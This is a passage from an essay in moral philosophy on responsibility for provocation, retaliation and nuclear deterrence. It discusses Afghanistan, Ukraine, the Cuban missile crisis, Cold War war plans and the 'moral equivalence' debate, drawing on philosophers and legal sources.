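In "Provocateurs" (2013), the legal philosopher Kimberly Kessler Ferzan asks why criminal law often denies a plea of self-defence to someone who picked the fight. She distinguishes provocateurs from initial aggressors. If a man attacks with a knife, he is an initial aggressor, and his victim may use force against him. If he only shouts insults, he is a provocateur. Anyone who hits him does wrong, but he may lose the right to hit back because he started the fight. On Ferzan's view, he loses it only if he knew he was risking a violent response and had no justification or excuse for taking the risk.

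If we treat states in the same way, American provocation could never have given Moscow a right to invade, because money for medicine and leaflets was not an attack. Someone who provokes an attack loses his own claim of self-defence, but the United States had no such claim to lose because nobody had attacked it. Still, if Brzezinski had engineered the invasion, his government could hardly have cited it as an emergency that obliged it to act. The Afghans would still have had the right to resist, and to accept weapons from anyone who offered them, because they had not provoked the invasion.

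Provocation can also excuse. Many legal systems treat a killing less severely if the victim's conduct made the killer lose control. The Politburo's inner circle was far from losing control when it decided to invade. It had weeks to reflect, overrode the objections of senior generals, and had the decision written by hand so that the Kremlin's typists would not see it.

### Normal and proper responses

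Unlike Ferzan, Kaiserman asks how far a first actor is responsible for what somebody else does in response. In one of the English court cases he draws on, a passenger who fears for his life jumps from a recklessly driven coach and breaks his leg. In another, someone is hurt chasing a horse that got loose because its owner was careless. We readily hold the careless person fully responsible in such cases, and Kaiserman suggests that this depends less on whether that person could have foreseen the response than on whether the response was a "normal" or "proper" thing to do. If the passenger had no reasonable alternative to jumping, we treat the driver's recklessness as enough to explain the broken leg.

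The Soviet leaders could have kept refusing to send troops, as they had for nine months. They had also accepted a similar loss in Egypt. Its president, Anwar Sadat, expelled thousands of Soviet advisers in 1972, and the country later became a major recipient of American aid, but Moscow did not invade. Egypt did not border the Soviet Union, so a defender of the invasion could argue that American missiles there would have been less alarming than in Afghanistan. But nobody had offered Amin missiles, and American diplomats were wary even of meeting him.

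As Kaiserman notes, "normal" can mean usual or permitted. The invasion was arguably usual, since the Soviet Union had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when it feared losing control there. But if a reaction only had to be usual to count as normal, a state could make its neighbours more responsible for its next invasion by invading often. The court cases suggest that "normal" means permitted, because the passenger and the horse-catcher did nothing wrong. Still, by Weber's ethic of responsibility, officials must answer for a violent reaction that they foresee, whether or not it is permitted.

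Kaiserman's view also explains why an American trap would not have cleared the Soviet leaders. In a variant of his trolley case, someone deliberately sends the trolley towards ten people, knowing that the operator will divert it and kill one person instead. The operator is still responsible for that death, because she acted for reasons. Only something like hypnosis would remove her responsibility. Even if Haslam is right that Brzezinski fed the Politburo false reasons, its members decided for themselves that those reasons warranted killing Amin and occupying his country. False information can excuse a mistake about the facts, but the invasion would not have been a proper response even if the information had been true.

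### Whether rebels may discount reprisals

The rebels could also foresee that their enemies would strike back at civilians. Dobos thinks that people facing mass murder may rebel however they expect other countries to react, and that their rebellion is justified, not merely excused, because an excuse would imply that they had no right to defend themselves.

However, he limits this to harm that falls on outsiders. He sets aside reprisals against the people the rebels are fighting for, because they stand to gain from the rebellion and might consent to the risk. That excludes most of the civilians Soviet forces killed in Afghanistan, so his argument can't show that the rebels, or the Americans, were entitled to ignore those deaths.

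Consent might still show that the risk was fair to the people who faced it. A great many Afghans plainly chose to fight. Thornton had heard that Pathans (Pashtuns, the country's largest ethnic group) did not greatly mind dying in battle against a godless government, and replied that he had never been able to ask a dead one whether it had been worthwhile. A family that was bombed because guerrillas had passed through its valley, however, may have had no say.

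Dobos's argument about outsiders who help applies more directly to Washington. He imagines a bodyguard who can save a man from a murderer but knows that the murderer will then kill dozens of others in anger. Dobos argues that if the man may defend himself anyway, he can pass that permission on to his bodyguard or to any willing stranger. A state might similarly act as the agent of an oppressed people abroad. Dobos accepts that a police officer could not act for the man in this way, because she owes the other potential victims equal protection, but he doubts that states have taken on such a duty.

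An agent can have motives of her own, as the World Court accepted for states acting in self-defence, but she loses the permission she derives from her principal if she pursues them at the principal's expense. An American official who wanted the war to drag on because it weakened the Soviet Union would not have been acting for the Afghans. Dobos also assumes a rebellion that is likely to succeed quickly and with little direct harm. In early 1979 Thornton thought the insurgency did not directly threaten the regime in Kabul, and most of his colleagues doubted that helping it would achieve much.

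### Arming the resistance

The United States did far more to sustain the war than to provoke it. Carter authorised weapons on 28 December 1979, and the first shipment reached Pakistan in less than two weeks. According to Spiers, American aircraft flew Soviet-made rifles, machine guns, mines and anti-tank rockets to Saudi Arabia, and Saudi aircraft took them on to Pakistan. Under President Reagan the programme grew to several hundred million dollars a year, hundreds of times the sum Carter had approved in July 1979.

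Brzezinski told Jay that the Afghans would have fought on and won without American help, because they also had money from the Persian Gulf. But in December 1979 he had told Carter that the resistance had to continue, and that this meant more money as well as arms. If the resistance did need American help, American weapons enabled many of the later deaths, including those of Afghans whom Soviet forces killed because the war went on. As with Cambodia, there is a dispute over how heavily to weigh such deaths.

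But arming the resistance was better justified than bombing Cambodia. A foreign army had killed the country's ruler, and Afghans were trying to drive it out. A quick Soviet victory might have saved lives, though the regime Moscow was defending had already killed many of its opponents, and some 300,000 Afghans had fled to Pakistan before the invasion. Outsiders have no right to tell people in that position to surrender to reduce casualties.

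That justification depends on the weapons serving the Afghans' purposes. According to Tobin, Carter's officials wanted only to harass the Soviets, while Reagan's later tried to defeat them. Giving guerrillas enough weapons to keep fighting and dying, but too few to win, is hard to defend unless the supplier has a good reason to hold back. The United States had one in 1980, because Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, hesitated to pass on anti-aircraft missiles for fear of a sharp Soviet reaction. But that fear was a weaker reason for keeping the war going if nobody expected the guerrillas to win.

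The justification weakened again when the Soviet occupation ended in February 1989, yet Washington and Moscow went on arming opposing Afghans until the end of 1991. If either had stopped alone, the other's client would probably have won. But that could not justify either of them in prolonging the war without seriously trying to stop together, as they eventually did.

In the 1998 interview, Brzezinski defended the policy by its results. He asked what mattered more to world history, "some agitated Moslems" or the liberation of Central Europe. He was answering a question about Islamic militants, but his comparison leaves out the main harm, the deaths of Afghans. It also assumes that the war brought down the Soviet Union, which had a failing economy and restless republics as well. Many Czechs and Poles had good reason to be glad of the outcome, but that does not show that Afghans should have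 suffered for it.

### NATO and the invasion of Ukraine

The argument over provocation returned when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and an essay on ZNetwork draws the parallel with Afghanistan. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, that NATO's enlargement was the main cause of the crisis. Haslam, who defends the Afghan trap, makes a related case in *Hubris* (2025), subtitled "The American Origins of Russia's War against Ukraine". The subtitle is apt because the war could have American origins and still be Russia's responsibility.

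The evidence of foresight is much better for Ukraine than for July 1979. In February 2008 William Burns, the American ambassador in Moscow, warned that Ukrainian membership in NATO was the "brightest of all redlines" for Russia's elite. Two months later NATO's leaders nevertheless declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members, without saying when.

How much NATO enlargement contributed to the war is less clear. When Russia seized Crimea, Ukrainian law barred the country from joining any alliance. In 2021 President Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests that Ukrainian neutrality might not have satisfied him. Russia did not attack Finland when it joined NATO in 2023, though this more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia. But Moscow demanded a written end to enlargement in December 2021, and Ukrainian neutrality was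 central to the peace talks of spring 2022. Putin may well have wanted Ukraine to be both neutral and subordinate to Russia.

The closest Afghan parallel to Ukraine is Amin, whom Moscow feared losing to the West, rather than the rebels the CIA was paying. Ferzan's distinction applies to both countries. Offering an alliance to a state's neighbour is not an attack on that state, so it gives that state no right to invade, even if the offer was reckless. Mearsheimer's supporters reply that great powers usually react violently to hostile alliances on their borders. That may be true, and it is a reason for caution, but it does not justify the violence.

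A fair criticism of NATO's leaders is that in 2008 they made a promise that alarmed Russia and gave Ukraine no protection. Dobos discusses the political scientist Alan Kuperman's theory that the hope of foreign rescue encourages weak groups to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Studies have found little evidence for the theory in other conflicts, and it fits Ukraine imperfectly because Ukrainians did not start the war. But if Western leaders did expose Ukraine to a danger they did not intend to share, they wronged Ukraine, and Russia cannot use that wrong to excuse its invasion.

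## The Cuban missile crisis and the threat to destroy cities

In Afghanistan and Ukraine, one government chose to invade, however much others had alarmed it. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a war, but together they came close to one that would have killed people in both countries and many others. The crisis killed very few people, so the two governments mainly have to answer for the risk they took.

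### How the danger grew

American policy had given Cuba good reason to want protection. In April 1961 exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose army beat them within three days. That November President Kennedy approved a campaign of sabotage against Castro's government. American crews were also installing fifteen Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, within range of Moscow. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resented the Jupiters, and he gave the defence of Cuba as his reason for sending nuclear missiles there in the summer of 1962.

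Khrushchev sent the missiles in secret, although Castro's envoys had asked him to announce a defence agreement openly. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, Soviet officials repeatedly denied installing nuclear missiles, and most of the continental United States would have been within range. Kennedy had not expected "so reckless and risky an action", according to an account published by the JFK Library (2007). In September he had publicly warned Moscow against putting such missiles in Cuba, which made it harder for him to back down when a U-2 spy plane photographed the sites in mid-October.

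On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is normally an act of war. The air force chief, Curtis LeMay, wanted to bomb the missile sites instead and had told Kennedy that a blockade "will lead right into war", Time reports.

Several incidents on 27 October could have started the fighting. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot, and another U-2 strayed over Siberia. American destroyers dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing until a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, dissuaded him. Castro had just urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded.

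Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear missiles for use against an invasion. The Harvard Gazette (2007) reported that their commanders could fire them without asking the Kremlin, but Soviet records released later show that Moscow forbade this during the crisis. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the long-range missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove the Jupiters.

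Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that he had thought the odds of war were between one in three and even. The Harvard Gazette attributes the same range to historians, along with an estimate of 100 million dead. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, wrote that the confrontation had brought the world to the "abyss". But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, afterwards put the risk of nuclear war at no more than about one in a hundred, because he trusted both leaders' caution. Michael Dobbs, who wrote a history of the crisis, told an interviewer in WUSF's *On The Brink* (2008) that the two men were "pretty much on the same side" by the end and that the real risk came from chance events. If so, their caution is less reassuring than Bundy thought, because neither of them could control what happened aboard the submarine.

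### A risk that two governments made

Suppose two drivers race on a public road and a pedestrian jumps clear just in time. Neither driver can claim that he was responsible for only half the danger, because there would have been no race without him.

Suppose the chance of war was about 33 per cent, Kennedy's lower figure, and that it would have been nil if Khrushchev had sent no missiles and 1 per cent if Kennedy had tolerated them. The deployment then added 33 percentage points to the risk and Kennedy's response added 32. These add up to 65 points, nearly twice the actual risk, so they cannot be shares of a fixed total. Zimmerman would presumably hold each government responsible for the whole risk. Kaiserman would probably hold each responsible for somewhat less, since each only contributed to it, like two gunmen whose bullets were both needed to kill. On either view, a government cannot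 subtract its opponent's recklessness from its own.

The two governments may still deserve different amounts of blame. Kennedy rejected the air strike most of his advisers had pressed for, and he could argue that tolerating the missiles would have encouraged Khrushchev to try something worse in Berlin. That justification depends on how much the missiles mattered. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought they barely changed the military balance. Richard Walton, a critic of Kennedy, argued in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that going to the brink was irresponsible and unnecessary. Kennedy could have confronted Khrushchev privately before committing himself on television, but a private warning would have given Soviet crews time to finish the sites.

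Each side could say that the other had moved first. The Bay of Pigs invasion partly supports the Soviet case, because a state that has been invaded may ask an ally to help prevent another invasion. That would justify sending troops, which Khrushchev also did, but the long-range missiles threatened American cities rather than an invading army. Hiding them made things worse, since a secret weapon deters nobody until the enemy learns of it. The American Jupiter missiles in Turkey weakened Washington's standing to complain about missiles near its border, but they did not make the Cuban deployment any safer.

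Which government acted first matters least to the people who had no part in the dispute. If the crisis had led to nuclear war, fallout could have killed people in Mexico or Finland, who had consented to neither government's policy and would have had an equal complaint against both. Both leaders deserve credit for the compromise that ended the crisis, but they should not have created the danger.

### The war plan

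The risk was so grave because of what each side had threatened to do. In the spring of 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, a consultant to the American defence secretary, drafted a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Kennedy's name. The question was how many people in the Soviet Union and China would die if the military carried out its plans for general nuclear war. Ellsberg expected the Chiefs to have no answer.

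Ellsberg (2009) recalls in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff promptly sent a graph that began at 275 million immediate deaths and rose to 325 million after six months. In reply to a second question, they added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe. Fallout might kill another 100 million people in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral neighbours such as Finland, Austria and India. The total came to about 600 million, excluding anyone killed by Soviet weapons.

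Historians have not found this document, according to Burr (2023). A surviving 1961 report by the Joint Chiefs estimated that a full attack would kill 108 million Soviet citizens, half the population, and 212 million people in total when Chinese deaths were included. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives a further 2.3 million deaths for Poland. The two sets of figures differ greatly, but in both the planners foresaw hundreds of millions of deaths. The planners also left out deaths from fire, which Ellsberg thinks would have doubled the toll.

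The plan listed the same 151 "urban-industrial" targets whether the United States struck first or retaliated. It included Chinese cities even if China had no part in the war. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* reports that after one briefing on nuclear war, Kennedy remarked to his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race." By October 1962 a revised plan gave him some choice about whether to spare cities. The Soviet Union had far fewer weapons that could reach America, but it also threatened cities. In 1958 American analysts estimated that a Soviet attack in 1961 would kill 50 million Americans.

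### Blaming the aggressor for the retaliation

Defenders of plans to destroy cities argued that an aggressor would be to blame for whatever followed. An American general made this case in *Christian General's View*, published in Christianity Today in 1963. He reasoned that no ruler risks a war of conquest without his people's support, and that most people in an aggressor nation give it, if only by keeping quiet. He concluded that they share the guilt and that the nation's losses "can be laid to its own aggression". He conceded that children and dissenters were innocent, but blamed their own country for exposing them to danger.

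The argument relies heavily on people's silence, but we can infer little from silence in a police state about what people want. Nor do we usually think that people deserve to die for supporting a bad war, even when their support is real. In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the American Catholic bishops condemned retaliation against people "in no way responsible" for their government's recklessness, even after an enemy has destroyed American cities. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin adds in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) that however widely we spread responsibility within an aggressor nation, people in other countries who die of the fallout do not share it. The plan of 1961 would have killed Chinese people for a Soviet decision, and Finns because they lived near Leningrad.

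Farrell's *Justification of Deterrent Violence* gives a more careful version of the argument. Farrell holds that when a wrongdoer knowingly forces someone to choose between harming him and being harmed, justice allows that person to harm the wrongdoer. This principle explains self-defence well and may justify some deterrent threats, but it does not apply to a child in Kiev, who has forced nobody to choose. It also does not apply when a government retaliates after losing its cities, because the government has already suffered the harm and no longer faces that choice.

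Blaming the aggressor alone also conflicts with the usual defence of American policy in Cambodia, which uses Gewirth's principle to clear Nixon of the Khmer Rouge's murders. By the same principle, a president who orders retaliation is the intervening agent, so the Soviet attacker is not responsible for the Soviet citizens the president kills. Nobody can consistently accept the principle in the first case and reject it in the second. It makes more sense to blame the attacker for provoking the retaliation and the retaliator for carrying it out.

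Automating the retaliation would not excuse a state either. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, imagines a computer that automatically fires at the enemy's cities after an attack, without anyone on the retaliating side making a decision at the time. He argues that the leaders who ordered the program and the people who designed it would be responsible, because they had planned and intended the retaliation.

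### Threatening, risking and carrying out

Nearly all the moralists in this debate agreed that destroying cities in revenge would be wrong, but they disagreed about whether a state may threaten to do it. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared the threat to ending road deaths by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Walzer thought the comparison unfair, because the babies would suffer while people under nuclear threat lead normal lives. He still thought the threat wrong, just as it would be wrong for the police to deter murder by threatening to kill murderers' families, even if they never had to carry out the threat.

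Walzer still accepted deterrence for the time being. He argued that a state without nuclear weapons cannot defend itself against an enemy willing to use them, so "we threaten evil in order not to do it". He added that governments must take risks to find another way to keep the peace. But he also called the emergency permanent, which can give any government an excuse to delay that search.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, argued that the threat could be justified, not merely excusable. He imagined a nation that can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would detect a bluff. The intention will very probably prevent the attack, and retaliating would do no more harm than the attack but would certainly be wrong. Most philosophers had assumed that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka denied this for deterrent intentions,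 because they can affect other people's behaviour whether or not anyone acts on them. In his example, the intention makes it unlikely that the nation will ever retaliate.

To illustrate the reasoning, suppose an attack would kill 100 million people in the defending country and retaliation would kill 200 million elsewhere. The threat to retaliate reduces the chance of attack from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but it also means that an attack will bring retaliation.

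| Expected deaths | No threat | Sincere threat |
|---|---|---|
| In the defending country | 10 million | 1 million |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 2 million |
| Total | 10 million | 3 million |

The threat saves lives on balance as long as it keeps the chance of attack below about 3.3 per cent. Once an attack has happened, however, retaliation kills 200 million more people and saves nobody, so the reasons for making the threat are no longer reasons for carrying it out. The table, unlike the total, also shows that the threat protects the defender's own citizens partly by placing a new risk on foreigners, many of whom have no say in what either government does. The calculation has a serious weakness, because nobody knows the real probabilities and a small change in them reverses the answer.

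Kavka drew a further paradox from the case. A rational and good person could not form the intention to carry out the threat, knowing there were conclusive reasons not to act on it. Kavka called such a person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue" and suggested that it might even be right for him to try to make himself worse. The philosopher David Gauthier avoided the paradox by arguing that if it is rational to adopt the threat, it is rational to carry it out. His position is consistent, but it would require a president to kill millions of people for the sake of a policy that had just failed.

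Others avoided it in the opposite way, by condemning the intention. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, sets out their argument in three steps. Using nuclear weapons in the ways deterrence requires would be wrong. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do. A credible deterrent requires that intention. A defender could attack the last step by saying that the leaders were bluffing or had not made up their minds. McMahan saw no evidence of either under Reagan, and thousands of officers were training to obey the order anyway.

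McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but disliked the argument that it is wrong because of the intention behind it. He wrote that if the intention is bad because it corrupts those who hold it, then the victims are the officials in charge, when the people who matter most are those who would die if deterrence failed. His objection shifts the focus from what leaders intend to the danger they impose. The missile crisis supports him, since a submarine captain might have started a war that neither leader intended.

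The American bishops held that no one may intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence, yet they gave the strategy a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". Their conditions were that the deterrent exist only to stop others using nuclear weapons, that it involve no attempt at superiority or plans to win a nuclear war, and that it be a step towards disarmament. American officials assured the bishops that they did not target civilians as such, but admitted that a large attack on "military" targets, of which there were sixty in Moscow alone, would kill almost as many people as an attack on the cities.

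Ramsey had hoped that fear of such unintended deaths would be enough to deter an enemy. Walzer replied that a strategist who relies on civilian deaths to make his threat work can hardly call them a side effect. The bishops at least refused to excuse deaths on that scale, judging them disproportionate even if unintended. That left them with the question the philosopher Anthony Kenny posed in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), whether any use of nuclear weapons is both justified and extensive enough to support the threat. *Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, a critique of the bishops' letter, objected that they had left it ambiguous whether any use at all was permissible. If no use is permissible, it is unclear what their deterrent threatens.

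In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), the Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez concluded that the West must give up its nuclear deterrent, even if the Soviet Union kept its own. They argued that the Western threat was the public act of a whole society, so a president's private decision never to carry it out would not make it a bluff. In their view, officials who maintained the system and citizens who supported it shared the intention to kill innocent people. They also argued that the deterrent's benefits could not justify it, because there is no common scale for weighing deaths against the loss of freedom.

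They thought the Soviet threat was real and expected that unilateral disarmament would probably lead to Soviet domination. Their position is the most consistent of those that condemn the intention, and the hardest for opponents to accept. Someone who thinks outcomes can be compared, even roughly, will struggle to agree that a tiny chance of committing a great wrong must outweigh a large chance of suffering one.

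Governments found the question uncomfortable too. *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?* describes an official who could easily answer campaigners' technical claims about cruise missiles but found it difficult to answer people who simply wrote that the weapons were wicked.

### Reprisals and the law

A belligerent reprisal is an illegal act of war that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Walzer gives an example that seems to have worked. In the summer of 1944 German forces were executing captured French partisans. Partisan commanders at Annecy learned that the Germans had shot eighty and were about to shoot more. They waited six days for a reply to an offer made through the Red Cross, then shot eighty German prisoners. Apparently the Germans executed no more partisans after that.

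Walzer still calls the shootings murder, because the prisoners were helpless and had not ordered or carried out the executions. He allows that "They did it first" has some moral force, since the French broke the rules to restore them, while the Germans broke them for advantage. This makes the French less guilty than the Germans, but it does not give them the right to kill innocent prisoners.

The Geneva Conventions forbade reprisals against prisoners in 1929, and in 1949 governments extended the ban to civilians in occupied territory. The ban still did not protect civilians in an enemy's own cities, and Walzer thought nuclear deterrence was the reason. In 1977, Article 51(6) of Additional Protocol I forbade all reprisal attacks on civilians.

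Several nuclear states did not fully accept the Protocol's limits. The United States never ratified it. Britain ratified it in 1998, but its government told Parliament that the Protocol's new rules did not regulate nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1998). Britain also accepted the rules protecting civilians only on the basis that its enemies would observe them too, according to the text in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*. If an enemy deliberately attacked British civilians, Britain claimed the right to respond with otherwise forbidden measures, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. France made similar declarations when it joined in 2001. The Soviet Union kept its missiles, but it had ratified the Protocol in 1989 without reserving a right of reprisal.

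The law professor Lindsay Moir argues in *Reserving the objectionable* (2024) that the British reservation is impermissible because it is incompatible with the Protocol's object and purpose. Even if he is right, it is unclear whether the ban also binds states that never joined the Protocol. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists customary rules that forbid reprisals against people the Geneva Conventions protect and allow other reprisals only under strict conditions, so the status of civilians in enemy territory remains open to argument. In 1996 the World Court advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and it was adopted on the president's casting vote.

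Even the old, permissive law would not have permitted the attack that the Joint Chiefs described to Kennedy. The Naulilaa arbitrators had already required proportionality, and the attack would have killed people in countries that had committed no offence. It would also have destroyed the only government that could have ordered Soviet forces to stop.

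## The Oxford debate of 1984 and the comparison of two records

The dispute over nuclear deterrence intensified in Britain in November 1983, when American cruise missiles began to arrive there. On 27 February 1984 the Oxford Union, a student debating society, debated a broader motion, that American and Soviet foreign policy were morally no different. The historian E. P. Thompson, a leader of the campaign against the missiles, spoke for it. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, spoke against it and won by 271 votes to 232, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Weinberger Conquers Oxford* (2012). A report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, *Lost the votes but won the argument* (1984), put the losing side at 240.

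Thompson was a critic of the Soviet government who had left the British Communist Party in 1956, the year Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian rising. According to Weinberger's (1984) reply, Thompson granted that Americans enjoyed freedom of speech, press and religion, but argued that the motion concerned how the two states behaved abroad, not what it was like to live in them. He held that a menacing Western posture had led to the Soviet missile deployments, and he wanted the two halves of Europe to come together and be rid of nuclear weapons. Jeya Wilson, a doctoral student from New Zealand, also supported the motion, because she did not think small countries should be "satellites or sycophants" of either power.

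Weinberger answered that a country's foreign policy grows out of its political system. Americans could vote out a government whose policy they disliked, and Congress could bring home the American military trainers in El Salvador within a day. Perhaps five men in the Kremlin had decided to invade Afghanistan, and nobody else could reverse the decision. Soviet troops were still there after four years, while the American troops who invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada in October 1983 had already left.

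Fewer than a hundred people died in Grenada, which shows that invading Afghanistan was much worse, but not that invading Grenada was justified. The UN General Assembly deplored the Grenada invasion by 108 votes to 9, a larger majority than in its vote on Afghanistan. Weinberger also gave reasons that concerned Grenada alone. About a thousand American medical students were living under a curfew, with soldiers threatening to shoot anyone on the streets, and neighbouring governments had asked for help. Whether those reasons justify the invasion doesn't depend on what happened in Afghanistan.

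A student asked Weinberger whether an immoral act became less immoral because people had a choice about it, and whether the victims of regimes that America supported thought their torture more moral because Congress had approved. Weinberger replied that Americans could stop such a policy and Soviet citizens could not. That is a good reason to prefer the American system, and to expect it to correct more of its mistakes, but it doesn't answer the question. On Kaiserman's account, responsibility depends partly on control, so a public that could stop a policy but lets it continue is, if anything, more responsible for it than a public that could not.

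Another student objected that Americans had been deceived about Vietnam. Weinberger insisted that the public had known what was going on, and had ended the war "very quickly" once a majority turned against it. Gallup found a majority calling the war a mistake in August 1968, but American troops fought on until 1973. Nixon's officials falsified records to hide the first B-52 raids on Cambodia. In the winter when Weinberger spoke, people paid by the CIA were mining Nicaragua's ports, and American newspapers did not report the agency's role until April.

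Voters who can change a policy may also change it for the worse. On 27 February 2025 the Union debated the motion again, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, and this time passed it by 155 votes to 125, according to Cherwell's *Oxford Union believes there is no moral difference between American and Russian* (2025). The Oxford Blue, another student newspaper, linked the result to Donald Trump's return to the White House.

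### The attack on "moral equivalence"

In May 1985 the Shavano Institute, a division of Hillsdale College in Michigan, held a two-day conference in Washington in cooperation with the State Department. Its programme, *Moral Equivalence* (1985), quoted Reagan's remark that democracies have serious injustices but should still distinguish themselves from systems that excuse their defects in the name of an ideology. Kirkpatrick, who had just left her post at the United Nations, gave the opening talk, "The Myth of Moral Equivalence".

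Kirkpatrick thought Soviet propaganda measured Western democracies against their own ideals, which no society fully meets, and misrepresented Soviet practice, so that listeners would conclude the two were much the same. In passages reproduced in *On Moral Equivalence* (Muehlenberg, 2022), she summed up the Soviet position as "We are no worse than you". A single flaw in an American election would count as contempt for political equality, and any American use of force as proof of a lawless society.

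She was right that it is unfair to compare one country's practice with another's promises. The remedy is to compare practice with practice, but the American flaws remain under that comparison. *Moral Equivalence and Donald Trump* (Dionne, 2016) quotes her warning that NATO could not survive if its members came to believe there was no difference between the superpowers. That may well be true, but a belief can endanger an alliance and still be correct, so the warning has no bearing on whether a given criticism is correct.

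Tom Wicker, a columnist for the New York Times, had refused to attend the conference. He said he did not consider the two countries morally equivalent and had no respect for anyone who did. He wanted to judge the American government by what it did and by its own high ideals, and he feared that the conference would turn into self-congratulation. Another columnist, Michael Kinsley, wrote that he knew of nobody who believed in moral equivalence. Michael Novak, a Catholic writer who spoke at the conference, reported both replies in a newspaper column, *Using 'Moral Equivalance'* (Novak, 1985). He answered that judging acts was not enough, because the Soviet Union also deserved blame for its system and for the doctrine that justified it. He added that an American writer who criticised his government as Wicker did might win a prize, while a Soviet writer who did so would end up in psychiatric detention.

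Conservatives did find people who seemed to hold the view. Partisan Review (1986) quoted a Smith College student who wrote that Americans should not judge human rights elsewhere "until our country is perfect", and the novelist E. L. Doctorow, who thought that each superpower used the other to justify its assassinations and invasions. Neither statement requires the two countries to be equally bad. The student was saying that Americans had no standing to blame anyone. Doctorow was describing an excuse that both governments used, and on the evidence of Cambodia and Afghanistan he was right. The magazine also listed the diplomat George Kennan, who had devised the policy of containing Soviet power, among the thesis's "upholders", which suggests how widely people had begun to apply the label.

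The phrase "moral equivalence" outlived the Cold War, and critics have complained about its use ever since. In Eureka Street's *Moral equivalence*, an Australian commentator called it a "conversation stopper", useful for closing down discussion of Iraq or refugees.

### Buckley's old ladies

William F. Buckley, the conservative founder of National Review (not related to the reporter in the Mekong Delta), made a memorable argument against moral equivalence. Murray (2024), in *Things Worth Remembering*, dates it to a 1988 speech. Buckley was answering demonstrators who equated Reagan's defence budget with that of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In the version he later gave the columnist William Safire, posted by Claremont McKenna College, he said this was like equating a man who pushes old ladies out of the way of a bus with a man who pushes them into its path, because "both push old ladies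 around."

Buckley was right that two acts can look alike and have completely different purposes. His example of a man pushing a woman out of the path of a bus is persuasive because everyone can see the danger. The man pushes the same woman he saves, a gentler push would presumably not have worked, and the worst she can expect is a bruise. The cases in dispute during the Cold War were seldom like this. The Cambodian villagers under the B-52s were not the people the bombing was meant to protect, and officials disagreed about whether the threat it was meant to avert existed at all.

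Much of the quarrel between Kirkpatrick's supporters and Wicker's comes from treating three separate claims as one: that the Soviet Union was worse overall, that a particular American act was wrong, and that the act was the lesser evil. A person can believe any of these without believing the others.

The claim that the Soviet Union was worse overall is easy to defend if the comparison includes what governments did to their own people. Soviet police recorded nearly 700,000 executions in 1937 and 1938 alone, and the famine that followed the forced collectivisation of farms killed at least five million people. The Oxford motion called for a comparison of foreign policy after 1945 only, which is much harder. That comparison must include Afghanistan and the occupation of Eastern Europe on one side and Vietnam and Cambodia on the other, and the answer depends partly on how much weight we give to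 deaths that each power enabled others to cause.

But even if one record were clearly better, that would settle little about any single act. If a surgeon leaves a clamp inside a patient, the patient has a complaint even if another surgeon loses far more patients. Similarly, a Timorese family bombed by American-supplied aircraft in 1978 had the same claim against Washington whatever was happening in Soviet labour camps. An offset fails because it subtracts wrongs against one group of people from wrongs against another.

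### What a lesser evil has to prove

Anyone who defends an act as the lesser evil must show that something worse was likely to happen, that the act had a good chance of preventing it, and that no less harmful course would have done as well. The adversary's record is relevant because it is evidence of what the adversary would do if it won. A government that has murdered its opponents in one country may well do so in another.

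Defenders most often skip the requirement about less harmful courses. Suppose a government expects 40,000 deaths if it does nothing and 15,000 if it bombs. It will say that bombing saves 25,000 lives. But if it could also negotiate a withdrawal with 8,000 expected deaths, bombing is not the lesser evil, because it is expected to result in 7,000 more deaths than negotiating. The adversary's wickedness does not change this comparison.

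The historian John Lewis Gaddis took up the dispute after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *On Moral Equivalency and Cold War History*, Gaddis (1996) urged historians to rethink their approach to the period and use a moral framework instead of a materialist one. New evidence from Soviet and East European archives supported him. He cited Norman Naimark's research on the Soviet occupation of eastern Germany, where Red Army soldiers raped women on an enormous scale, and Geir Lundestad's description of the American position in Western Europe as an "empire by invitation". A history is poor if it leaves out this difference between the two occupiers, which people living in Berlin in 1946 could see without any theory.

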